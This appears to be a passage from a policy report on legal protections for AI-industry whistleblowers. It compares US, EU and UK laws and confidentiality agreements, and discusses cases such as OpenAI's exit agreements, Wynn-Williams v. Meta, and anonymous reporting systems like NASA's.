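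Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove that the dismissal was retaliation. That is probably true of the public, but a court could order OpenAI to produce the relevant records, including those showing the date of the complaint, any investigation, and the treatment of other managers facing similar findings. The two accounts also conflict less in law than they seem to. If the discrimination complaint was genuine and her objections made executives more willing to act on it, she could win step four. OpenAI would then win at step five only if it could show convincingly that it dismisses managers for such conduct anyway. Claims by the three researchers dismissed in October would raise much the same questions.

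### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), would create a U.S. federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, in any role. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress, or inside the company to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act.

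The bill protects reports of AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct fits one of these definitions. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. The engineer could report a failure to respond to such a danger without identifying a statute that the company had broken. Luskin wants the bill to also cover breaches of a company's internal safety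 protocols, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024 as an example.

The bill protects later cooperation more strongly than SB 53 does. It covers "initiating, testifying in, or assisting in" an investigation or case of a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or an investigation by Congress. It also includes former employees and bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so it could help someone whose old company blacklists or otherwise punishes her for testifying after she has left. However, it doesn't cover testimony in private lawsuits. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, an OpenAI employee who testified for Hugging Face would not be assisting an agency or Congress.

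An employee who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. The Labor Department would apply the burdens of proof in the aviation law. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a federal jury.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year time limit, which applies to lawsuits. Employees must first complain to the Labor Department, and they may have far less time to do that. The bill adopts the aviation law's procedures for these complaints, including a 90-day deadline. Unless Congress adds a longer one, as it did in Sarbanes-Oxley, a dismissed engineer who spent four months looking for a lawyer might be too late.

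### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The bill is not law. Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. Who objected, and why, does not appear to be public.

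Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress's annual defence policy bill. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors.

The defence bill then stalled in the Senate, where Democrats blocked debate on 14 July over Iran and the overall level of funding. The House passed its own version eight days later by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that might include the bill, and said negotiators were still talking and might publish the text that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process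 For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* describes continuing disputes over Iran and over military cooperation with Israel. Until the text is published, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it contains the whistleblower amendment.

If S.1792 is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again with Democrats in control of both chambers. Even if it passes, it would probably not help people dismissed in 2026, because it has no clause on past conduct and courts normally presume that new liabilities apply only to later events.

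Congress could also weaken the state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has since been reworking it to override only less stringent state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear how either version would affect SB 53's employee protections. Section 1102.5 is probably safer because it is a general employment law.

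### What the bill's supporters want changed

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps insiders at AI companies, supports the bill but wants amendments. Gitau and colleagues set them out in an analysis that the Initiative published in July with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank. Their most important criticism concerns third-party evaluators.

Staff at an evaluator such as METR may see that a developer reported test results selectively or designed a test to understate what a model can do. But the bill defines an employer as whoever pays the individual for the work, so it would protect METR's employees against METR but not against OpenAI. If OpenAI ended METR's access or asked METR to take a researcher off the project, that researcher would have no claim against OpenAI. The same applies to METR's contractors, such as Ryan Greenblatt.

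Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence that person's work through a contract. They cite *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court applied Sarbanes-Oxley to employees of a public company's private contractors. This precedent supports only part of the proposal, because the employees in that case complained of retaliation by their own employers, the contractors, whereas an evaluator's staff mainly need protection from the developer.

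Access for evaluators is largely voluntary, so developers could object that companies may agree to fewer arrangements if they risk a lawsuit whenever they end one. No developer seems to have made this objection publicly. Congress could reduce the risk of lawsuits by letting companies end access for documented reasons unrelated to a report, which step five of the test already allows an employer to prove.

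Gitau and colleagues also want to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law has them, the bill does not define them, and an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects a reasonable belief even if it is wrong.

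The wording causes more trouble for a first report. An engineer who finds a disabled monitor and tells her manager the same day has little reason to believe that the company has already failed to respond. If no federal law has been broken, her message may not be protected, although a second message a month later might be. She may also not know what executives did after her first report. The federal employees' statute has worked for decades without such a condition, which weakens a company's possible argument that removing these words would protect employees who report dangers it had disclosed and was already managing. Neither Grassley nor the large developers appear to have answered the criticism in public.

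The double back pay may also be worth less than it sounds. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, 44 to 57% of it in equity. Courts disagree about whether unvested equity counts as back pay. If a court counted only the cash, doubling it would give an engineer roughly what she would have earned anyway. Other damages might make up the difference, but she could not rely on that when deciding whether to report.

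Employees on work visas can lose the right to stay in the country if they are dismissed, but the bill does not mention immigration status. It also does not cover reports of breaches of state AI law, help given to a colleague making a disclosure, or warnings to the press and public. Gitau and colleagues would add all of these, along with fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation. They also propose interim court orders, a presumption of retaliation for 90 days after a report, and a ban on contracts that discourage reporting, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

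### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute. It covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including former staff, job applicants, self-employed people, and contractors' and suppliers' workers. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the directive. They can report inside the company or to a public authority, and in some cases go public, for instance when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent. The directive does not protect people who report a danger that breaches no duty in force under the AI Act or other listed EU law.

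The directive protects evaluators better than S.1792. It forbids retaliation by cancelling a contract for goods or services, and it also protects organisations the reporter works for. If a European evaluator's employee reported a developer and the developer then ended the evaluator's contract, both the employee and the evaluator might have a claim.

The directive is less explicit about later cooperation. It defines a report as any oral or written communication of information about breaches, which should cover answers to an authority's follow-up questions, but it leaves testimony in court largely to national law. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had justified reasons for its actions. National laws must provide full compensation. A researcher employed in San Francisco could report to the European Commission's AI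 Office, but a European court might not be able to do much if she were dismissed in California.

UK law has no AI-specific whistleblower protection. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or one of a few other wrongs. A danger is enough, so the engineer would not need to identify a broken law. She could tell her employer or an official body prescribed for the subject. The conditions for telling a journalist are much stricter.

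In Britain, a dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the sole or principal reason for it. For lesser harm, such as a demotion, the disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer. The executive dismissed in January would have a harder case under the British dismissal test than under the contributing-factor test. She would lose if a tribunal found that the discrimination complaint was the main reason for her dismissal and her objections a secondary one. Britain sets no upper limit on compensation for whistleblowers.

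The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 has no separate clause for witnesses, so each later statement must itself qualify as a protected disclosure. The Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892 makes it an offence to punish someone for evidence given in good faith to a parliamentary committee or a statutory inquiry, but it does not cover evidence given in court.

### The laws compared

| Law | Who has protection | Subject and recipient | Later testimony and help | Burden of proof | Main remedies |
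|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger or breach of SB 53; to the Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors or certain colleagues | No separate clause | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence from employer | Court orders, legal fees |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any job | Any breach of law; to an agency, superior or colleague with authority | Yes, before a public body | Same as SB 53 | Lost pay, reinstatement, penalty up to $10,000, legal fees |
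| New York Labor Law 740 (the RAISE Act has no protection) | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Breach of law or danger to the public; to a supervisor or public body | Yes, before a public body, including a court | Employee proves retaliation; employer may show other grounds | Reinstatement, back pay, possible punitive damages |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of public companies, subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud or breach of SEC rules; to a federal agency, Congress or supervisor | Yes | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence from employer | Reinstatement, back pay, special damages |
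| Dodd-Frank | People who have reported to the SEC in writing | Breach of securities law; to the SEC | Yes, in SEC investigations and cases | No contributing-factor clause; courts usually ask for a closer link | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
| S.1792 (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security lapse, breach of federal law, or poor response to danger; to agencies, Congress or superiors | Yes, for agencies and Congress; private lawsuits left out | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence from employer | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
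| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone with a work connection, including suppliers' staff | Breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law; to the company or an authority, sometimes the public | Follow-up answers probably; court testimony depends on national law | Employer must justify its action once employee shows a report and harm | Full compensation under national law |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and other workers | Crime, breach of legal duty, danger and some other wrongs; to the employer or a prescribed body, others on stricter terms | No separate clause | Principal reason for dismissal; material influence for lesser harm | Uncapped compensation, possible reinstatement |

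## Can a confidentiality agreement stop a reporter from cooperating?

A confidentiality agreement normally can't stop a reporter from obeying a subpoena or telling the police about a suspected crime, but it can stop her from helping an outside evaluator or answering a journalist. Fear of a lawsuit may also keep her from conversations that the law protects.

### Five kinds of agreement

Employees of AI companies sign agreements when they join, leave or settle a dispute. People often call all of these NDAs, but they restrict different things.

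| Agreement | What it can usually restrict | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Employment non-disclosure agreement | Sharing model designs, test results or user data with outsiders | Ban criticism that uses only public facts, or block legally protected reports |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Public criticism, even if it is true | Block legally protected reports, or (in California) hide unlawful acts at work |
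| Severance terms tied to equity | Access to extra money or shares, in return for a signature | Make payment depend on silence towards the SEC; taking back equity already earned is legally doubtful |
| Settlement | Talk about the dispute and the sum paid | Excuse anyone from a subpoena |
| Arbitration clause | The employee's access to court, by sending disputes to a private arbitrator | Bind a regulator, which never signed it |

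A subpoena overrides all five, because a private promise of secrecy is not a valid reason to refuse one. The company can still ask a judge to seal documents or limit who sees them, and its private conversations with its lawyers usually stay privileged. Some agreements also require the employee to tell the company about a subpoena, which gives it time to object.

Courts also generally refuse to enforce a promise to hide a crime from the authorities. This is of limited help in AI safety, because many dangerous incidents break no criminal law.

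When a reporter approaches a regulator unasked, the protection depends on the statute. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, but this ban has the same gaps as the protection and does not mention reports to Cal OES. Section 1102.5 forbids company policies that stop employees in any job from reporting a suspected breach of law to a government agency. The federal bill, S.1792, would make waivers of the rights it creates unenforceable.

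The engineer can therefore answer the Attorney General's subpoena no matter what she has signed. But he can't send one unless he knows about her, so her freedom to contact him first may matter more to the investigation than her duty to answer.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

The best-developed federal rule against confidentiality agreements that block reporting is securities law's Rule 21F-17, which the SEC (2011) adopted with the rest of its whistleblower programme. eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* gives the current text, which begins, "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Such actions include enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one. The rule exempts agreements about certain information from the legal representation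 of a client.

The rule lists enforcement only as an example of a violation, so asking someone to sign a clause can also break it. An employee who has signed a ban on talking to outsiders cannot be sure the company will not enforce it, so she might never call the SEC. The company then has nothing to enforce, and a rule that covered only enforcement would miss the clauses that are most effective at keeping employees silent.

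The SEC took this view in its first case under the rule, against the engineering company KBR in 2015. KBR had witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that the company could discipline or dismiss them for discussing the matter without permission from its legal department. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped and no attempt by KBR to enforce it. KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a page by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower.

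In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over its separation agreements, which let former employees report to the SEC but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC objected because the award persuades many people to take the risk of reporting. The case matters for AI because several frontier developers have also been privately held. In *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, the lawyer Keith Paul Bishop writes that the SEC rule's broad wording, "no person", means it could seemingly apply to anyone.

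J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements with clients who had received credits or settlements. The agreements allowed clients to answer questions from the SEC but not to contact it first. The law firm Paul Hastings has since advised investment firms to check their agreements with investors as well as those with staff.

The review *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* finds similar problems in separation agreements and other employee documents from 2015 on. All the cases it examines settled, so they do not show whether a court would accept the SEC's broad reading if a company challenged it.

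Rule 21F-17 also covers only reports to the SEC about securities law. It protects the conversation if the engineer tells the SEC that executives lied to investors about monitoring, but it does not apply if she tells California that the monitoring was off. A second part of the rule helps with later cooperation. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff can keep talking to her directly without asking the company's lawyers for consent.

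### Trade secrets

A company can also sue under trade-secret law, even if the employee never signed anything. A developer's trade secrets may include its training methods, model designs and unpublished test results. Since May 2016, a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has given reporters immunity from such claims. GovInfo's *Exceptions to prohibitions* reproduces the text.

To qualify for immunity, a reporter must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to an attorney, and must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*. She can also disclose it in a court filing under seal. If she sues over retaliation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as the documents stay sealed. PolicyRisk explains that the immunity also covers contractors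 and consultants.

This immunity covers some reports that SB 53 does not. Cal OES staff are state officials, so the engineer could send them a confidential design document to show how the company had broken the law and be immune from a trade-secret claim. SB 53 would not protect her from dismissal for that report.

But the immunity has several limits:

- It requires a suspected violation of law, so a warning about a lawful but dangerous test may not qualify.
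- METR is not a government body and a journalist is not an official, so neither is a safe recipient.
- A Senate committee may count as a group of federal officials, but testimony at a televised hearing is not "in confidence".
- The text covers liability under trade-secret law and does not mention breach of contract. A company might sue over the contract instead, although a court could refuse to enforce it against a report to the authorities.
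- It does not excuse obtaining material by illegal means, as Lexaris shows in its copy of the statute, so taking company documents carries separate risks.

Employers must mention the immunity, or a policy that explains it, in contracts about confidential information. An employer that leaves out this notice cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the federal trade-secret statute. The immunity applies even without the notice, but an employee who has never heard of it may act as if it didn't exist.

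### Secrecy after a dismissal or settlement

Under California's Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, a separation agreement cannot ban employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The act covers harassment, discrimination and anything else the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. A company can still keep the amount paid under the agreement secret.

California's main statute on settlements stops the parties from hiding the facts of harassment and discrimination claims filed in court or with an agency, but it does not cover AI safety. If the engineer settled her claim over the dismissal, the agreement could probably forbid her to talk publicly about a test that was dangerous but legal.

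Another California law, section 1670.11 of the Civil Code, voids contract terms that waive the right to testify about alleged crimes or sexual harassment by the other party. It applies if a court, agency or legislature has ordered the testimony or asked for it in writing. An investigator who suspects a crime should therefore request a former employee's testimony by letter instead of relying on a phone call.

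Reporters cannot waive the protections of the EU's Whistleblower Directive by agreement. The directive also shields them from liability for breaking a confidentiality duty if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. British law voids contract terms that bar protected disclosures. Neither law gives people a general right to publish what they know.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

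OpenAI's former exit agreements show how a company can use money to silence people without suing them. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a release that included a lifelong non-disparagement clause and forbade them to mention that clause. Employees who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the sales in which staff turned their equity into cash, a serious threat because the company's shares had no public market.

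Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that spring. He has estimated that the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. Others signed, and because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no criticisms or had promised not to voice any.

OpenAI reversed its policy within days of the report. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

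Altman's defence may well be accurate about the clawbacks, but it does not show that the terms were harmless. As in the KBR case, a threat can deter people without being carried out.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the 13 signed anonymously. They asked companies for four commitments:

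1. Do not ban criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
3. Let staff discuss risks openly, while protecting trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth commitment is the most controversial, because companies that accept it agree to tolerate some breaches of confidentiality. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists. But the letter did not specify who would decide that a channel had failed, and an employee and her company would often disagree about that.

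In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for the SEC, that employees needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities, and that employees had to waive whistleblower awards. The KBR and Monolith cases concerned similar terms. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

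The SEC has not announced a penalty against OpenAI over these agreements. We can infer little from this about whether the agreements broke the rule, because the agency seldom confirms investigations and does not have to explain why it drops a case.

Outsiders know less about the terms that frontier developers use now, since companies rarely publish their contracts. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In that month's version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 have criticised the company freely, which suggests that it really has retreated from non-disparagement. They presumably must still keep its technical secrets.

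### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Facebook, now Meta, dismissed Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, in August 2017. Her reports concern sexual harassment, China and the targeting of teenagers with advertisements, but her case shows how far a company can go in enforcing a broad non-disparagement clause.

Two weeks after her dismissal, Wynn-Williams signed a severance agreement that banned "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta, its staff or its products and required disputes to go to arbitration. In her *Complaint* (2026), she says she signed under duress because she needed health cover for herself and two small children, and because Meta would not reimburse more than $300,000 in business expenses unless she signed. Meta responds that she agreed to arbitrate when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Eslinger's *Facebook Whistleblower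 Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (2026).

She later sent the SEC a 78-page report. She says she sent it in 2024, but KQED dated it to March 2025. She also complained to the Justice Department and published a memoir, *Careless People*, that March. Meta asked an arbitrator for an emergency order four days before the book's American publication date.

The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing without Wynn-Williams and ruled for Meta on 12 March 2025. He found that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Wynn-Williams says Meta had sent notice of the hearing to an old email address that no longer worked. Gowen's order bans her from promoting the book or making critical comments about Meta to anyone, whether or not she believes they are true, except for statements her severance agreement permits. It also requires her to retract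 earlier criticism where she can.

The order did not bind the publisher, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller. Meta's spokesperson called the book false and defamatory, and many former employees disputed her account, according to Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book*. Gowen did not rule on whether the book was true, because Meta's claim was about breach of contract.

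Wynn-Williams asked him to cancel the order. He refused on 31 March and, by her account, suggested that the order also barred her from talking informally with American and European lawmakers. He reasoned that they might repeat the book's claims to the public.

Nine days later she testified against Meta before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Meta would not tell a reporter whether it planned to seek sanctions over the testimony. The sanctions requests she describes in her complaint concern other public appearances.

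In March 2026 Meta asked a second arbitrator, who now had the case, to fine her $1,500 for each alleged breach of the order, in addition to the $50,000 its main claim already sought for each breach of the severance agreement. The arbitrator postponed a decision on the fines but told her she had probably broken the order if she chose to appear at an event where she knew, or should have known, that her presence was likely to encourage book sales. On 31 May she sat silently through a technology panel at the Hay Festival in Wales, and Meta then asked for further sanctions over her appearance.

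She sued Meta in federal court in June 2026, arguing that both the order and the severance agreement were invalid, as Ortutay (2026) reported. Her main argument is about free speech. The First Amendment restricts the government and usually does not apply to a private company. But her lawyers contend in Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arb. Award and Motion for P.I* (2026) that the arbitration rules allow an arbitrator to grant only what a court could grant, and that no court could lawfully impose this ban. Meta's best reply is that she accepted money in exchange for some of her freedom to speak, as people do in many settlements.

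She also relies on a 2022 federal law that lets workers avoid arbitration in sexual harassment disputes. The law would not help most AI safety reporters, and judges can read it narrowly even in employment cases. In 2025 a Manhattan judge sent another former Meta employee's retaliation claims to arbitration because her suit did not adequately allege sexual harassment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025).

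On 4 September 2026 the federal judge ruled that Wynn-Williams had waited too long to sue. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that she waived her challenge in court by first taking part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for more than a year. Anyone who receives a similar order should ask a lawyer at once whether they could lose the right to go to court by defending themselves in the arbitration.

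The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October, but no result appears to be public. She was still under the order as of 4 December, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*. In a Guardian essay that Wilkins quotes, she describes rehearsing sentences before saying them.

### A right to testify is narrower than freedom to speak

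Wynn-Williams could tell a Senate subcommittee what she knew about Meta, but she could not repeat it in a television interview or respond publicly when Meta called her a poor performer. This matters to investigators because unanswered attacks can damage a witness's credibility before she testifies.

The ban on informal talks with legislators may harm an inquiry the most. Congressional staff usually talk to a witness before a hearing to learn what to ask and which documents to request. A witness who can speak only at the hearing has about five minutes for an opening statement and then depends on questions from people who may not know the subject. House Democrats learned of the warnings about OpenAI's monitoring from a newspaper. An order like the one against Wynn-Williams would forbid a former employee to speak to the newspaper and, on the arbitrator's reading, to the legislators' staff.

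Her agreement dates from 2017, and California would probably not allow such a broad clause in a new one. Meta's board told shareholders in 2022 that it did not require staff to sign non-disparagement clauses that would prevent them from discussing workplace conduct. But Californian law protects talk of unlawful acts, so a non-disparagement clause may still bind a former safety researcher who thinks a legal product is too dangerous to release.

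### What companies have good reason to keep secret

Developers do have information to protect. A rival or hostile government that learned how a model was designed could copy years of work. Details of a security flaw can help attackers until someone fixes it. An employee who published the vulnerability behind the July breach of Hugging Face could have caused further break-ins. Logs and test records may also contain private conversations that users never agreed to make public.

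Confidentiality can help safety. A company is more likely to show METR its internal records if it trusts METR's staff and contractors not to pass them on. Engineers may also write more candidly about failures if they don't expect the press to publish their words.

These reasons justify limiting who receives sensitive details, and narrow exceptions to a confidentiality agreement can respect most of them. The Attorney General can receive a model design in confidence, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. A reporter can describe a security flaw to the people who can fix it and tell everyone else only that it exists. Investigators can usually work with logs with users' names removed.

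A company should not be able to keep evidence of a suspected breach from the authorities, since it would then be the only judge of its own conduct. It could object that a government office may leak or be hacked, and that an employee may misjudge what an investigator needs. An agency that collects frontier developers' secrets will also attract spies. These risks are good reasons to use secure channels and to send a summary before the full files.

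None of these reasons supports a ban on criticism based on public facts. The usual defence of non-disparagement clauses is that a company that pays to end a dispute should get some peace in return, which is a reasonable argument for barring insults about a former manager but a weak one for barring safety concerns. Anthropic's 2024 promise suggests that a company can exempt safety concerns and keep the rest of the clause.

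Narrow exceptions work less well when the secret itself is the danger. For example, the technique at the center of the September leak at OpenAI makes less of a model's reasoning readable. OpenAI can plausibly call it a trade secret, yet outside researchers need to know about it to judge whether humans can still monitor the model. An employee could explain it in confidence to a regulator if she suspected a violation of the law. If the technique is legal, the federal immunity for trade secrets probably does not cover even that conversation, and the public could not debate the technique until the company chose to disclose it or somebody broke a contract.

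## Can an anonymous reporter still answer investigators' questions?

A company cannot dismiss or sue a reporter it cannot identify. She can still answer investigators' questions if she reported through a two-way channel and keeps checking it. But if she testifies, the court and the other side will normally learn who she is.

### Anonymous, confidential and de-identified reports

People use "anonymous" loosely for arrangements that leave investigators with very different options:

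- **Anonymous:** nobody except the author knows who wrote the report.
- **Confidential:** the recipient knows the author's name and keeps it from others, such as her employer.
- **De-identified:** the recipient knew the name at first and then deleted it, usually along with other identifying details.

Suppose the engineer writes that monitoring was off "during Tuesday's test", and the company ran three tests that Tuesday. If her report is confidential, an investigator can call her and ask which one she meant. If it is an unsigned letter, he has to demand the logs of all three or give up. If the recipient has de-identified it, he can find out only if somebody asked her before deleting her name. *National Confidential Reporting Schemes*, an article on aviation safety, says the main drawback of anonymous reporting is that nobody can call the author back.

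Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. A reporter usually has to show that her manager knew or suspected she wrote the report, which may be difficult if the report was unsigned and the manager guessed privately.

### NASA's aviation reporting system

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, but it had no way to warn others, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), a presentation by the director of the reporting system that grew out of the crash.

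The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA to receive the reports, because it expected people to report more freely if the regulator never saw their names. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name, address and phone numbers.
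2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix it.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something, and adds the answer to the record.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as a receipt. It keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove the names of people and companies, and make details such as the date less exact.
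6. NASA destroys the original. If analysts chose the report for full analysis, the edited version goes into a public database.

The phone call is the only chance to ask the reporter follow-up questions. An investigator who thinks of a better question a month later can't ask it, because NASA no longer knows who filed the report.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA does not use their reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unqualified. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. She must have reported within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it, and she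 can prove the date with the returned strip.

NASA's promise of confidentiality does not cover reports of accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to send it these reports, and forwards any it receives to the responsible agencies with the names still attached.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works well for learning about hazards, because the recipient of an alert can usually check the hazard directly. In 2023, after an alert about a holding pattern, an FAA office found that two of its charts showed different directions for the pattern. It could correct the error without knowing the pilot's name. NASA received 106,087 reports that year, and the FAA says the system has never had a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

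NASA's reporting system is far less useful to a prosecutor. Hooey states that its purpose is to learn why something happened instead of who did it, and that it is neither a whistleblowing system nor an enforcement system. Once NASA has returned the identification strip to the reporter, it cannot name her as a witness. She could come forward with the strip, but it would prove only that she had filed a report about a particular event. Since NASA has destroyed the original report, she would need her own copy to show what she wrote.

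An AI version of NASA's aviation reporting system could collect near misses, such as an engineer forgetting to switch monitoring back on after a test. But engineers would be harder to persuade to report than pilots. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it licenses them and can punish them. AI engineers have no licence to lose and mostly fear their employers, and a regulator's promise of leniency would not bind those employers. Engineers would also be easier to identify. NASA can hide a pilot among thousands of reporters a month, but there are only a few frontier developers, and readers would still recognise OpenAI in an account of the Hugging Face breach if its name were deleted. A breach that serious might also count as an accident, in which case its reporters would lose confidentiality altogether.

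### Mailboxes that work in both directions

A two-way mailbox lets an investigator ask questions without knowing the reporter's name. The reporter gets a code or password when she files and uses it later to read messages and reply.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, has had a whistleblower tool since November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can attach documents, follow the progress of a report and answer questions through a secure inbox while remaining anonymous (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The office's channel for ordinary complaints requires a name and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*), so an insider who uses the wrong form gives up her anonymity.

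An anonymous inbox lets investigators question a reporter only as long as she keeps logging in. If she loses her password or becomes too afraid to continue, they can't reach her, just as if she had sent an unsigned letter. They also can't summon her without knowing who she is, so the inbox can help them find logs and witnesses but can't replace her testimony.

Progress updates alone do not let investigators question a reporter. NASA's reporting system for its own staff and contractors gives reporters who leave contact details a case number, which they can look up on a public status page. Looking up the number gives the reporter some information about the case but gives investigators nothing new.

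SB 53 (State of California, 2025) leaves a similar gap. To send the monthly updates it requires, a company needs some way to reach an anonymous reporter, most obviously a mailbox. But the statute does not require that channel to let investigators ask questions or let the reporter correct their misunderstandings. A company could comply by sending a message each month that its review was continuing.

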